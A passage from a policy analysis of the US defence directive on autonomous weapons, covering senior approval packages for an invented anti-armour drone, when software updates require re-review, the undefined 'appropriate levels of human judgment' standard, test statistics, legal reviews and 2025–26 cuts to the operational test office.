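This drone would need senior approval, as would a US equivalent of the Harpy. The problem of the scattered tank formation described in Just Security does not arise, because no operator selects a formation. The Secretary of the Army submits the drone for approval before the Army decides to enter formal development.

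**The package before formal development.** The part on human judgment would describe what people decide and when. The commander chooses the rectangle, the time and the types of vehicle after checking what is known about civilians and friendly troops in the area. Drawings of the control screen would show how the operator confirms those choices and can cancel the attack while the radio works. The officials would then have to decide whether this is an "appropriate" level of judgment, a term the directive leaves flexible.

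For the limits on time and area, engineers would explain how the drone determines its position when the enemy jams satellite navigation. If its estimate could be wrong by 300 metres, the drone might have to stay at least 300 metres inside the edge of the rectangle. If a weapon cannot keep to its limits, the directive allows it either to stop or to request input from an operator. With its radio jammed, this drone can only stop, so the engineers would also explain in the package how it disarms its warhead and where it comes down.

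The part on non-targets would list things that could look like an enemy vehicle on camera, such as tractors, armoured ambulances and the Army's own troop carriers. It would also give the confidence level the software must reach before the drone attacks. With a higher level, the drone would attack fewer tractors by mistake but would also miss more tanks. The Army would have to justify the level it chose, and might add a rule against launching the drone when friendly armour is inside the rectangle.

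The package would include a safety and security analysis of how the drone could fail and what would happen if it did. The design might prevent the warhead from arming outside the rectangle, and encryption might stop an enemy who captured a drone from loading a different map.

The test plan would cover farmland, woodland and snow, with testers using decoys, smoke and camouflage nets as an enemy would. It would also have to justify the number of trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 100 hits the wrong thing, testers would need about 300 independent attack runs without an error. They would probably do many of these in simulation or without a live warhead.

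The AI plan would address the department's five principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To make the system traceable, the Army could record the source of every training image. Making it governable is harder, because that includes being able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. An operator cannot switch off a drone that has lost its radio link, so the plan would need to show how the drone detects a fault and stops by itself. The last part would be a preliminary legal review, completed in coordination with the General Counsel.

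Two or three years later, before fielding the drone, the Army would submit it for review again, this time with test results. As evidence on human judgment, the Army could include records of an exercise in which battalion commanders drew rectangles and launched unarmed drones. Those records might show whether commanders chose sensible areas and whether operators cancelled attacks when testers drove a mock civilian convoy into the rectangle.

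Suppose the test report shows that the drone made 310 attack runs and twice chose a combine harvester as its target. Engineers retrained the recognition software and installed the new version within six days, and the testers repeated the runs. This would help to show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly, but to decide whether it was reliable enough, the officials would also want to know how the new version performed and whether other farm machines could cause the same mistake.

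The safety section would confirm that the arming lock and encryption work on production drones. It would also list who will watch for changes after fielding and which changes should prompt a warning, such as an enemy putting false turrets on lorries. The Army would include its manuals and training course, with evidence that commanders understand the drone's limitations. A trial of the control screen could test whether tired operators can tell if the warhead is armed. The package would end with the AI assessment and the completed legal review.

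If the officials approved, the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems could make the remaining purchasing decisions. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo Hegseth signed on 29 June, put that manager in charge of the smaller classes of military drone. If this drone belonged to one of those classes, the manager would normally act as its milestone decision authority and decide when it was ready for mass production. The manager could also halt its fielding.

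The memo does not mention the directive or the senior review, and nothing in it removes the need for either approval. However, three of the four officials who could decide on the invented drone would also sit on the executive board that advises the manager, and the board is meant to get drones to troops quickly. These three are the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for research and acquisition. The memo does not name the policy under secretary as a member, though the Deputy Secretary can add others. The memo also tells other parts of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". Board members might know the programme better, but they would also have more reason to want it to succeed.

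### When a change needs new approval

An approval covers the weapon the officials examined. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially enough to "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

The directive does not define "substantially", so whether an update needs a new review depends largely on how the original approval described the weapon. Suppose the Army replaces the invented drone's recognition software with a new neural network that looks for the same six vehicles. If the approval covered a particular network, the replacement is a different algorithm and probably needs review. If it covered any software that recognises those vehicles in the approved conditions without exceeding a stated error rate, the new network could fall within it. Defining the scope by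 performance makes more sense, because the danger comes from what the drone attacks, not how its code is structured. But the people who test the update would then in effect decide whether senior officials review it.

Other updates to the same drone are easier to judge. These are applications of the 2023 wording to an invented weapon, not official rulings.

| Update | What changes | Probable result |
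|---|---|---|
| Correcting the battery display | None of the five | No new review |
| Retraining on more pictures of the six vehicles in approved terrain | Algorithms | No new review if performance stays within what the officials approved |
| Adding mobile rocket launchers to the target list | Targets | New review |
| Adapting the drone for use in towns | Environment, and probably algorithms | New review |
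| Letting several drones divide targets among themselves | Algorithms, and possibly missions | New review, unless the original package covered it |
| Filtering out a new type of heated decoy | Algorithms and expected countermeasures | Depends on whether the original package anticipated such decoys |

The comparison is with the version the officials approved, not the previous version, so twenty small updates could add up to a substantial difference even if none would need review alone. To notice this, the Army would have to keep comparing the drone with its original approval package.

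Programmes must document a finding that a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require them to document a finding that an update falls within an earlier approval, so paperwork may not help much with updates. The directive also does not specify who makes the finding about an update, although a service can ask the working group for advice.

The two-stage process also suits software badly. A three-week update may have no Milestone B or preliminary design review to mark the start of formal development. A service could reasonably ask for both approvals together, but the directive does not provide for this.

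An update that needs no new approval may still need new tests. After a weapon's initial operational testing, further changes must be tested to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. The operational test director can require more testing if an update adds an "operating state", meaning a condition such as searching, attacking or returning to base, or changes how the weapon moves between those states. If an update let the invented drone keep searching when its navigation failed, instead of returning to base as before, testers might have to repeat the operational test of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service says that machine learning, for example, could change a weapon's operating state and require new tests.

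The rule on modified versions does not clearly apply when conditions change but the weapon stays the same, such as when an enemy starts using decoys that fool the drone. The monitoring that officials verified before fielding should detect the problem. Commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval, so they could not send a drone approved for open country into a town just because its software was the same.

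### Who receives requests in 2026

The office named in the directive may no longer exist under that name. In October 2025 the Department of War still listed "Force Development and Emerging Capabilities" among its policy offices. The September 2026 list on its policy website has no office with "Emerging Capabilities" in its name, but it does include one called Strategy and Force Development. A reorganisation took place in between. Inside Defense's *DOD chart mapping policy shop reorganization* (2025) described the changes in a memo of 8 October 2025 as a major reshuffle of the officials under Elbridge Colby, the policy under secretary.

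Strategy and Force Development looks like the successor, but it is unclear whether it handles weapon reviews. The Department of War's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy and Force Development* lists duties that include strategy, long-term trends and planning scenarios, but does not mention weapon reviews. The older office's page, the Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, did not mention them either, though it listed taking part in the department's requirements and purchasing processes. That page was still online in July 2026, so the website is poor evidence of when the office closed, or whether it did.

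The working group's status is also uncertain. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described it as part of the current process and gave the same member offices as in 2023. This confirms what the directive provides for, but not that the group has met recently.

Services would still need approval if the office were missing. The directive addresses requests to the under secretary for policy and mentions the office's director only for routing. The under secretary can assign the work to someone else. But a service submitting its first autonomous weapon may again find it difficult to work out where to send the request, a practical question Scharre raised about the 2012 version.

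## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Human judgment comes first on both lists of what the senior officials must verify. The Department of Defense's general policy requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines 17 terms but not this phrase.

The requirement applies to the weapon's design, meaning what the weapon allows people to decide. The armed services must separately certify that they have trained operators to exercise that judgment. Because the policy names commanders as well as operators, some of the judgment can come from someone who does not operate the weapon. At the first approval, officials also consider how the military plans to use the weapon, so their decision on the same hardware could depend on the plan.

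### The official explanation

The fullest explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. It describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. The United States repeated this explanation almost word for word in a 2024 submission to the UN.

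The 2018 paper argues that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. Its examples are the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Aegis and Patriot systems. All three can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. Patriot is an awkward example because of its accidental shootdowns in 2003, which the paper cites elsewhere as evidence that operator error often causes such failures and that better training could prevent them.

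People can exercise this judgment before the moment of attack. *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), a U.S. statement to the same talks, says that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use. The Congressional Research Service describes the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

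### Judgment, the loop and "meaningful human control"

The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each strike ("in the loop") or to be able to stop the weapon ("on the loop"). Those phrases describe what a person can do during an attack, but judgment also depends on what the person knows and has time to consider. The United States argued in 2018 that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. Conversely, a commander might think about an attack for hours before launching a weapon that nobody can call back.

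Automation can also help people carry out their intentions. The 2018 paper's example is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger passes. The example shows a machine doing what a person wants without asking first, but it is an easy case because almost no pilot wants to crash. Attacking a target is a harder case because people can disagree about whether to do it, and the facts that matter may lie outside the range of the weapon's sensors.

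The main alternative to the US standard is "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2018) told the Geneva talks that most states used the phrase "human control", while a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment". Some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to stress that the control should be real. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It prefers "control" because the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

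The difference matters most when circumstances change after launch. If a hospital ship enters the area, the commander's earlier judgment does not help, however careful it was, unless the weapon recognises the ship or someone can act on the new information. Supporters of meaningful control would want a person to be able to intervene. The US standard can allow a weapon that nobody can contact, if its limits and the commander's preparation make such a surprise unlikely enough.

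The United States objects that "control" means different things to different governments and that ways of controlling weapons vary too much for general rules. It also argues that the law of war aims to protect civilians and that control is only a means to that end. In 2023, the department removed several uses of the word from the directive. According to Human Rights Watch, an official told campaigners that this was partly because people had asked how control differed from judgment. The deletion Human Rights Watch quotes concerned losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", such as hackers, so it did not reduce commanders' control over their own weapons.

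Neither side has a precise test. Tan pointed out in Just Security that "meaningful human control" is as ambiguous as the American phrase.

### Three cases

The table applies these ideas to three invented cases. The answers in the last column follow from the official explanation but are not official rulings.

| Case | Does a person approve each target? | Can a person stop the weapon? | Is the level of judgment appropriate? |
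|---|---|---|---|
| A commander activates a weapon for an hour in an empty area of sea | No | Only with a working radio link | Probably |
| The commander uses the same weapon near a port | No | Only with a working radio link | Probably not, without tighter limits |
| An operator approves targets chosen by software, each within seconds | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Not if the approvals are reflexive |

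Suppose the weapon is a drone that searches a square of open sea, ten nautical miles on each side, and attacks ships whose radar signals match those of enemy warships. The commander expects warships to pass through and knows of no civilian vessels there. The drone's two safeguards are a geographic boundary and a "signature" that civilian objects do not normally have. The United States has described both as ways to use even simple automation appropriately.

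The commander's one decision has to remain sound for an hour. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 15 nautical miles in an hour, so the commander needs to know about shipping well beyond the edge of the square. The political situation could also change. The 2018 paper notes that an attack on an authorised target could become an "unintended engagement" if the two sides agreed a ceasefire after the commander authorised it. That risk would no longer be small if the limit were a month instead of an hour.

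Near a port, a commander making the same decision can exercise much less judgment about the attack, because ferries, tankers and fishing boats come and go and the commander's information may be out of date within minutes. A warship's radar signature might still distinguish it from a ferry, but it does not show whether a ferry is passing alongside. Whether the attack would cause excessive civilian harm depends on where the ferry is when the drone strikes, which the commander cannot know at launch.

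The commander could shorten the search to a few minutes, restrict it to a naval dock or require an operator to confirm each target. In its 2024 submission, the United States lists similar precautions, including changing the time or place of an attack, warning civilians, monitoring the weapon and using a different munition. It also accepts that an autonomous weapon may be appropriate in one environment but not in another.

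Senior officials do not approve individual missions, so they would consider the port only if the approval package included it. If the package listed only "at sea", they might approve the drone while thinking of warships in mid-ocean and leave the harder decision about the port to a commander.

In the last case, software identifies vehicles from drone video and an operator approves or rejects each one. At ten seconds per target, one operator could approve 360 attacks in an hour. A person is in the loop for every attack, but if the operator merely accepts the software's choices, the official explanation implies that the arrangement fails the standard.

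A quick approval does not by itself prove that the person giving it exercised no judgment. An operator with five seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile has few facts to weigh, and a commander who quickly approves strikes on fixed targets may have studied the list the day before. It would help to know whether the operator has any information apart from the software's, how often operators reject its recommendations, and whether their superiors penalise them for being slow. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, September 2026).

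This case shows a weakness in the senior review. The weapon is semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, because a person formally selects each target, even if that person barely thinks about the choice. The three senior officials would review the sea drone, though its commander may have thought carefully. The service would still have to apply the human judgment standard to the exempt weapon, but those officials would not check its conclusion.

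### Whether a weapon can fail

Critics argue that officials cannot enforce a standard they have not defined. According to Human Rights Watch, neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* on the 2016 Geneva talks also found it unclear how much judgment the United States thought necessary for an individual attack. An official who wanted to approve a weapon could call almost any level appropriate. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the phrase had allowed senior officials to insist for years that the United States was not building "killer robots".

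The three senior officials decide whether the level of human judgment is appropriate for weapons that need their approval, and the services decide for exempt ones. But they all belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, and without a definition of "appropriate", an outsider who saw the whole approval package still could not show that they had decided wrongly.

The department's defenders reply that any fixed rule would suit some weapons and not others. They are right about the most obvious rules. Requiring a person to approve every target would prohibit the automatic mode of Aegis, which may be a crew's only protection against a large missile attack, but would still allow an operator to approve 360 targets an hour. Requiring that a person always be able to stop the weapon would rule out many ordinary fire-and-forget missiles. Technology also changes, and CNAS's *Statement at United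 Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argued that it made little sense to ban weapons because of the limits of current technology, which might improve.

However, the department could define the standard by listing the factors that officials must weigh, without fixing one level of judgment for every weapon. The United States and six allies have already proposed such a list in draft articles on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Under the articles, as the United States summarised them in 2024, whether a combatant may lawfully rely on an autonomous function can depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation.

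Those factors distinguish the cases fairly well. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and no good alternative to automatic fire. Near the port, the drone would probably perform worse, an operator could often confirm the target, and waiting ten minutes might do little harm. The articles concern legality, which is a minimum, but the same factors could also apply to the directive's stricter standard.

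Defenders can also point to the other criteria. However "appropriate" is defined, a weapon can fail review if it strays outside its area, if its display confuses operators or if nobody has tested it realistically. Klare is less reassured and reads the criteria as a road map to approval for designers who methodically check them off.

The criteria add content, but several of them depend on what the weapon's users intend. For example, its limits on time and area must be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If a commander wanted a drone to hunt across an entire sea for a month, a drone that did so would meet that condition. The legal review would cover whether this use was lawful, and training should teach the commander what the drone can and cannot do. The human judgment condition, which has no definition, covers whether any commander could know enough to make a sensible decision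 a month ahead.

### Attempts to define the standard in 2026

The president's order to revise the directive drew Congress's attention to the phrase. In June 2026 Gallego asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks if the revision limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The same week, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill in which it tried to specify what the standard requires.

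*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules would require weapons to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack. Weapons would also need fail-safes that enable manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These requirements improve on the word "appropriate" because an inspector could check whether a weapon meets them. They would also move the US standard closer to having a human on the loop.

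The draft's qualifications make these requirements somewhat less precise. It requires the features "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision and termination only "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a missile without a radio link could argue that supervision was not appropriate for its design. The fail-safe is also difficult because the draft calls for manual control to be available when an enemy jams a weapon, while the military often wants autonomy because jamming has made manual control impossible.

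The records could help most with the quick approvals. If they also showed how long operators took to respond and how often operators rejected a target, investigators could tell whether anyone was exercising judgment. Liang's list of features covers target selection but not response time.

The draft also makes the undefined phrase the basis of a prohibition. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it essentially bans using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Another phrase in the draft, "ultimate human responsibility", is associated with Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that he added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal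 force. It is easier to assign responsibility than to measure judgment, and the United States already held in 2018 that commanders are responsible for their decisions to use force, however sophisticated the weapon.

The committee based much of its draft on the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels actually measure the risk to human life or safety if a weapon fails to act as designed. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The bill does not specify how much more judgment a Level 2 weapon needs. Because it classifies weapons rather than missions, the sea drone would presumably be Level 2 both in the open sea and near the port.

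The bill's separate rules on monitoring would have more effect. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, and operators would need a way to deactivate it if it did not work as intended. A drone that spent an hour out of contact would break those rules unless it qualified for an exception. The defense secretary could grant one only after reviewing the weapon and finding it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defense committees, any of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. Because the comparison depends on the intended use, the drone might qualify for use on the open sea but not in the port.

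## What testing and legal review can establish

The Coons and Reed bill would have the defense secretary compare a weapon's reliability with that of its alternatives, which requires test data. The senior review also depends on test data, as well as on legal reviews. At best, tests show how often a weapon is likely to attack the wrong target in certain conditions, and lawyers judge whether using it in those conditions would be legal. Neither the tests nor the legal reviews can show that such attacks will never happen.

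### Verification, validation and the stages of testing

The Department of Defense requires "rigorous" verification and validation of the hardware and software in every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, but its 2023 directive defines neither term. Engineers normally use verification to mean checking that they built what the specification describes, and validation to mean checking that the result does what its users need. A weapon can match its specification and still be wrong for the job. The Patriot software that misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003 applied its criteria as written, but the criteria were too broad for the war in Iraq. Testers would probably have found nothing wrong by verifying the software, but they might have found the problem by validating it against the aircraft actually flying over Kuwait.

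Most of this evidence comes from developmental and operational tests. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and the government both run developmental tests, but only the government runs operational ones. Separate live-fire tests examine how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does. The table applies the main terms to the invented Army drone that searches for six types of armoured vehicle.

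| Activity | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the weapon meet its specification? | Does the software recognise the six types at the required distance? |
| Validation | Does it meet the need? | Is recognising the type enough if both sides drive the same tank, as Russia and Ukraine do? |
| Developmental testing | Where does the design fail? | Engineers fly the drone over parked vehicles and vary the light, angle and camouflage |
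| Operational testing | Can a military unit fight with it? | A battalion plans and launches attacks while testers jam the radio and set out decoys |

The directive's testing rules apply on every purchasing route and are meant to ensure that a weapon works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Because an adaptive enemy learns, the soldiers playing the enemy should be able to see what fools the drone and then do more of it, rather than rely on a fixed list of decoys written months before the trial. Testers must also attack the weapon's software repeatedly, as hackers would, and check that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", so this check is only as demanding as the requirements the service wrote.

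Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that may appear only when parts of a system interact. Suppose ten drones fly together and each can be searching, attacking or returning to base. The group then has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of states, without counting differences in where the drones are or what they can see. Testers can try very few of these in flight. They can simulate many more and investigate every result they cannot explain, but they cannot show that they have found all the unanticipated behaviour.

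Monitoring after fielding depends largely on combat, which is the most realistic test but produces poor data. An attack drone destroys its own recordings, it may send nothing back if the enemy is jamming it, and often nobody can inspect what it hit. Even with perfect records, detecting a change in performance would take time. A drone that chooses the wrong target in 1% of attacks has about an 8% chance of making three or more mistakes in its first 100, so three mistakes would not prove that it had got worse. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Pooling incidents from many units would make a real change easier to detect.

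### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone has a probability *p* of choosing the wrong target on each test run, and the runs are independent. The chance of completing *n* runs without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for *p* to find the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that remains plausible after a test with no mistakes. For 300 runs the bound is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.049. If the true error rate were higher, the drone would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without a mistake.

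For rare errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about three divided by the number of runs, if none of them produces an error. Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times as many runs, about 3,000. Any error during the test increases the number of runs needed.

| Wrong targets during the test | Runs needed for a 1% bound | Runs needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
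| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The invented drone attacked a combine harvester twice in 310 runs, an observed error rate of 0.65% with an upper bound of about 2%. Officials could not rule out the 2% rate, at which 1,000 drones launched in the same conditions would make about 20 attacks on the wrong thing. Repeat runs with no errors by the retrained software would lower the bound to just below 1%, but only if the testers used new scenes. If the engineers had trained the software on the harvester it misidentified, passing the same test again would mostly show that it could now recognize that harvester.

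The drone may have faults even if its test record is clean. A drone that averages one mistake per 200 attacks has a 22% chance of completing 300 test runs without a mistake.

Both assumptions behind these figures are easy to violate. If testers flew 300 runs over the same ten scenes in similar light, the software might produce the same output every time for a given scene. The evidence would then be closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26%.

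The trials must also resemble the battlefield. If testers divided 300 clean runs equally between farmland, woodland and snow, they would have only 100 runs in each, enough to bound the failure rate there at about 3%. They would know almost nothing about how the drone performs in towns. An enemy also doesn't pick conditions at random. If enemy soldiers discovered that a certain pattern on a roof made the drone attack empty barns, they could paint it on every barn in the area, and a mistake that testers saw once in 1,000 runs could then happen every day.

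Live runs need a test range, crews and target vehicles, so few programmes can afford thousands of them. According to GAO, the Army's test command simulates its vehicle ranges digitally, which lets it run far more repetitions and test in weather that is not available on the day. But 3,000 simulated runs without an error only establish a bound on the error rate in the simulator. Whether that bound holds in the real world depends on the simulated images containing the things that confuse a real camera, and testers need live runs to check that they do.

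A software update can void the result because the statistical bound applies only to the version that testers flew. Retraining a neural network changes numbers that it uses to recognise every kind of object, so the new version might get better at spotting tanks in snow but start mistaking lorries for troop carriers, which the old one never did. Engineers can rerun old tests to look for such changes, but they need new trials to make the same statistical claim about the new version.

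The directive requires less than that. It calls for checking an update's critical safety features with the best methods available, using automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". This is reasonable for a change to the battery display but less reassuring for a new recognition network, because a military service that updates its software every month could not fly 3,000 live runs for each version. The longer such a drone stays in use, the more the case for it depends on simulation.

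### Article 36 and the American legal review

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using that weapon "in some or all circumstances". The article does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings, so practice varies between countries.

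The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it as treaty law. The department's own policy has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The 2023 directive cites two general policies, on purchasing and on the law of war, and a third for non-lethal weapons. Even weapons exempt from senior review need a legal review, which must cover "all applicable domestic and international law". Lawyers in the service that wants the weapon normally write the review.

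Under the department's *Law of War Manual*, a reviewer first asks whether a specific rule bans the weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty in force bans autonomous weapons as a class. The reviewer also asks whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose. That depends mostly on the warhead, since aiming an ordinary explosive with software does not change the kind of injury it causes.

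The remaining ground for a ban is that a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it in a way that distinguishes military targets from civilians. A standard example is the V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at London in the Second World War and which was unlikely to hit a chosen target smaller than a city. If no ban applies, the reviewer considers whether any rules restrict how forces may use that type of weapon.

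For an autonomous weapon, discrimination is usually the difficult legal issue, and assessing it requires test data. A lawyer reviewing the hypothetical drone would want its error rate in each kind of terrain. The law of war sets no maximum error rate, so the bound of 1% or 2% does not settle whether the drone is lawful. The lawyer also needs to know what the drone hits when it is wrong, because an error rate counts an attack on an abandoned harvester the same as an attack on a school bus. Little of this information exists at the preliminary review, before formal development, when the lawyer is mainly assessing what the Army intends to build and how it intends to use it.

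### A lawful weapon and an unlawful attack

Legal reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, because even a lawful weapon such as a rifle can be used to murder a prisoner. They leave the judgment of each attack to the people who carry it out. Those people must direct the attack at a military target and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. The United States holds that these duties apply to people, not weapons.

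This division works well for a rifle, because the soldier who fires it usually sees the target and decides whether to shoot. But engineers make part of that decision for an autonomous weapon years earlier. When they set the confidence level at which the invented drone attacks, they determine how many tractors it will hit for every tank it finds, whichever commander launches it. A lawyer who treated this setting as the commander's responsibility would be leaving it to someone who may not know it exists.

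As defenders of the traditional approach can point out, commanders have always relied on engineers' choices, such as how a torpedo homes in on a ship, while remaining responsible for deciding where and when to fire. This works only if commanders know what those choices imply. Proportionality makes this harder, because the value of destroying a particular tank depends on that day's battle, and the drone has no information about the battle. The commander has to weigh that value in advance, for the whole search area and the full 30 minutes.

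A lawyer can therefore judge an autonomous weapon without considering a particular attack, but needs a description of how it will be used. A finding only that the drone is lawful would mean that some lawful use exists, which is true of nearly every weapon. A finding that it is lawful against the six vehicle types, in open country, where the commander has recent information about civilians, would be far more useful. Those conditions should match the ones in which testers flew it. The directive does not explicitly require the legal review to set such conditions.

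### Software that keeps learning

A one-time legal review assumes that the weapon will not change afterward. This can hold for a weapon that uses machine learning if engineers train the software, freeze it and send the same version to every drone. Each retraining then produces a new version that lawyers and testers can examine.

The directive requires a new senior review only when a weapon changes substantially, but its rule on legal reviews covers any "modification". On a literal reading, a drone that gets new software every month needs a new legal review every month, even while its senior approval remains valid. Lawyers could hardly review every minor correction, so somebody has to decide which changes might alter the legal conclusion. One workable rule would be to rerun a standard set of tests and consult lawyers if the error rate rises or the drone starts attacking a new kind of object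 by mistake.

Weapons that continue to learn after fielding are much harder to review. If 500 drones each adjusted their recognition software to what they saw, the Army would soon have 500 different versions, and neither the test results nor the legal review would accurately describe any of them. A change that a drone makes to its own software may not count as a "modification", because that word suggests that somebody decided to make the change. The directive does not prohibit learning in the field, and the monitoring it requires might reveal a problem only after the software had changed.

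The services could avoid most of this by collecting data in the field but retraining the software centrally, then testing each new version before sending it out. Updates would be slower, which matters when an enemy changes its jamming and decoys every few weeks. But without a step like this, the officials' approval would apply to software that was no longer in use.

### The office that checks the tests

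The services run most tests of their own weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks the operational tests of major programmes. Congress created the director's office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed. Under the 2023 directive, the office also evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the testing standards.

In a May 2025 Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth cut the office's staff and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office's redundant work had made it harder for the department to get the best weapons to troops quickly, and he expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

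That November he gave a broader justification, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is good for a weapon whose worst fault is that it sometimes does not work, since troops may prefer an unreliable drone to none. It is much weaker for a weapon that might attack its own side, because fielding it too early also increases operational risk.

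A later audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the memo, according to Military Times. GAO counted 45 in January 2026, up from 30. The land warfare group fell from 19 posts to four, then regained one. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

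Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any fielded weapon with a fault the office had missed.

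The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts do not explain all of the drop, since some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. The office's coverage of the middle tier, one of the faster purchasing routes, may matter more for autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, and the law does not explicitly require it to oversee any. The directive's testing rules still apply to the rest, but the service that wants an autonomous weapon could design, run and judge the weapon's operational tests with no independent check before the senior officials saw the results.

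The largest budget cut is proposed for 2027. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for operational testing in 2025, $336.1 million for 2026, and a request for $112.4 million for 2027, two-thirds less than the year before. News reports and members of Congress have described the 2025 reorganisation as a budget cut of nearly 80%, but these figures do not support that. The budget tables do not explain the 2027 request, so the savings promised in the memo are the closest thing to a stated reason.

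By contrast, Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties (letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would add a duty to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from public view. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is plausible for future reports but less convincing for the old ones, which adversaries had years to copy.

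### Testing earlier instead of less

GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing, which did not focus on autonomy, attributes programme delays to unrealistic original plans that tests bring to light, although officials often blame the testing itself. GAO's remedy is to start testing earlier and test more often.

GAO compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. Their testers also use "digital twins" (detailed software models of a product) and "digital threads" (which link its design and test data). The department's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not. GAO found no evidence that the eight programmes it examined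 had adopted these practices.

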